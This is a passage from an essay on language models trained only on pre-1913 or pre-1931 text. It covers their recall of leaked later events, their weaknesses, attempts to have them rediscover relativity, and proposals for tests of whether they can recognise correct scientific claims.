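All three models recalled few later events, but they also recalled few earlier ones. TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the earlier events and 0.6% of the later ones. If it recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, its training text covered roughly 3% of the later events. The true figure could be higher, because a model is less likely to recall an event from a single stray document than one described in hundreds of books. A weak model's low recall can therefore understate the leakage, and a better model trained on the same text might recall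 more of what leaked.

### Why the old models are weak

The main limit on these models is the small amount of text available to train them. TypewriterLM's collection contains 54 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and Talkie's contains 260 billion. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the modern model in Luo and colleagues' comparison, on about 15 trillion. The amount of text written before 1913 is fixed, but libraries can scan more of it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

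Levine and colleagues found that, because of scanning errors, a model trained on old text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same text typed out by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. They also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design and amount of computing, on text from the web. The twin did better overall, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap. The two models did similarly on tests of basic language and arithmetic.

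Some of the remaining weakness may be due to the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday reasoning questions in 19th-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0% but still scored higher.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, compared old and modern models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930, taking nearly all the answers from texts of the time. Talkie did best on one measure, which compared the probability a model assigned to the authentic answer with the probabilities it assigned to false or anachronistic ones. The order reversed when models had to write their own answers. Talkie got 22.6% on questions of knowledge and inference, compared with 96.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of these questions tested whether a model would decline to answer when the information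 was not yet known, so Astra can evidently imitate ignorance of later facts quite well, but that is different from judging a claim without knowing how it turned out.

For now, researchers have to use either models trained only on old text, which may be too weak to follow a scientific argument, or models whose training data includes later evidence about whether the claim was correct.

### The relativity test

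At a conference in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that researchers train a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). Hassabis expects an AI system to pass this test within a decade.

The date makes the test easier than it looks. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he wrote that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and in 1911 he used this idea to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on his papers would already have his starting premises, but it would still have to find the mathematics. That took Einstein four more years, and he made several mistakes along the way.

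Hla tried something similar with his pre-1900 model, Machina Mirabilis. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes the attempt, based on reporting in *Nature*. Hla gave the model descriptions of experimental results, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. But it could not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. It mostly imitated the style of old physics books.

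Hla concluded that the model was too small to reason in any meaningful way, although he saw glimpses of intuition in its answers. It is hard to know how much credit even those glimpses deserve, because someone who knew modern physics chose which experiments to describe and which of the model's many sentences to admire. A model that produces enough sentences that sound like physics will occasionally produce one that resembles a later theory. To judge the remark about pulses, we would need to know how often the model produced equally bold claims about light that were wrong.

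Hla, writing as mhla, says in *GPT-1905* that the later model has information about Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons but not about special relativity or the photon. It was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text and has the same number of parameters as its predecessor, so it is unlikely to reason much better.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have formed them, and that size is not the real obstacle. Before 1915, the only known observation that contradicted Newton was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy thinks a system that learns by reducing its errors would have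 added a planet too. He and Hassabis, both at Google DeepMind, seem to disagree about what such systems can do, or at least about language models that can't simulate the physical world. Zahavy's argument rests on one historical case, and since only Einstein made that leap, a model that failed to make it would have done no worse than other physicists.

### Recognising a theory is an easier task

Zahavy concedes that language models can choose the most plausible explanation from a list, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. Hardly any physicist in 1911 could have invented general relativity, but many accepted it after Einstein had stated it and astronomers had measured the bending of starlight. A model can therefore fail a test of inventing a theory even if it would have been excellent at judging that theory.

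There is some evidence that models judge answers better than they write them. Underwood and colleagues took poor answers that modern reasoning models had written and asked the same models to choose between each answer and an authentic one. The models rejected their own answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, they were judging whether a passage suited its period, not whether a claim was true. Similarly, many people who could not solve the puzzle about Linda accepted the right argument when they read it.

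To test recognition, researchers could give a historical model a claim from just before or after its cutoff, along with the evidence its supporters offered at the time, and ask how likely the claim is to be true. The test would need both true and false claims. For a model trained on text up to 1913, the true claims could include continental drift, Peyton Rous's 1911 report that a filtered extract could pass cancer from one chicken to another, and Einstein's light quanta, which Planck and his colleagues were still excusing in 1913 as a speculation in which Einstein had gone too far. The false claims could include Hanns Hörbiger's theory, published in 1913, that ice makes up much of the solar system.

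A test needs true and false claims that seemed about equally implausible at the time. Otherwise a model could score well by rejecting whatever sounded silliest, and Hörbiger's ice theory probably sounded sillier than light quanta then too. With a model trained only on old text, researchers can measure the probability it assigns to each claim before they give it the evidence, then match true claims with false ones that it rated equally unlikely. This doesn't work with a modern model, because its initial estimates already reflect which claims turned out to be true.

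The choice of cutoff also changes what the test measures. Wegener published in German in 1912, and an English translation of his book appeared only in 1924. TypewriterLM, which was trained only on English text, would have to judge continental drift on the evidence alone. Talkie's training data may well include the American geologists who dismissed drift in the 1920s, so to accept the theory it would also have to disagree with experts.

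The summaries of the evidence should not be written by someone who knows which side turned out to be right, since they could make that side's case clearer than the other's. Using the original papers avoids this problem, and their language is closer to the text the old models were trained on. But the papers are long, and Hla's model can take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time. The test should also include critics' objections from the time, because without them a model would be judging only one side of a dispute.

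Researchers could give the same test to Talkie's modern twin. The twin's training data includes the answers, so its score would show how much remembering them can help. If a historical model scored nearly as high, later text would probably have leaked into its training data. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff, so the comparison could not be exact.

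The number of claims matters as much as their quality. Suppose a model accepts 14 of 20 true claims and 8 of 20 false ones. Its d′ is 0.78, a respectable result, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 1.6, so the model might have no ability to tell them apart. With 80 claims of each kind and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.4 to 1.2. Finding 80 implausible claims from around 1913 that later proved correct would take several historians a lot of work. Many of those claims would be obscure, which is an advantage because obscure claims are less likely to have leaked into the training data.

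No published test appears to meet these conditions. The renaming experiment comes closest, but it used a modern model and three historical cases. The model also had to choose between two explanations each time, with no option to reject both.

### Which ways of reasoning work

A recognition test could also compare methods of judgement. In 2024 the AI researcher Lukas Finnveden proposed using models with no knowledge of recent decades to study which kinds of reasoning lead to true conclusions. Researchers could tell such a model to start from base rates, to follow the majority of experts, or to read a debate first, and see which instruction produced the best answers to questions whose answers are now known. Researchers can't run this experiment properly on people, because people can't forget the last 30 years or judge the same dispute afresh under each new instruction.

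A cutoff in the 1990s would be more practical than one in 1913 because far more text survives in digital form and scanning errors matter less. The science is also closer to today's, so a method that worked on it would be more likely to work now. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. Researchers built them mainly for finance, where a model that has already seen the share prices can't be used to test predictions. These models are small too, with at most 4 billion parameters.

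A later cutoff leaves less time to find out which claims were correct. Most specialists took more than 50 years to accept continental drift, so a test built on claims from the 1990s would contain mainly those that scientists could settle quickly. A method that did well on them might be good at recognising claims that are soon confirmed, as ceramic superconductors were, but poor at recognising ones that take decades to be accepted, as Wegener's did. The result would also depend on the model. A weak model may do worse when told to examine the evidence itself than when told to follow the experts, because it can't understand the evidence, while a stronger model could do better examining the evidence. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with models of several sizes before recommending either method.
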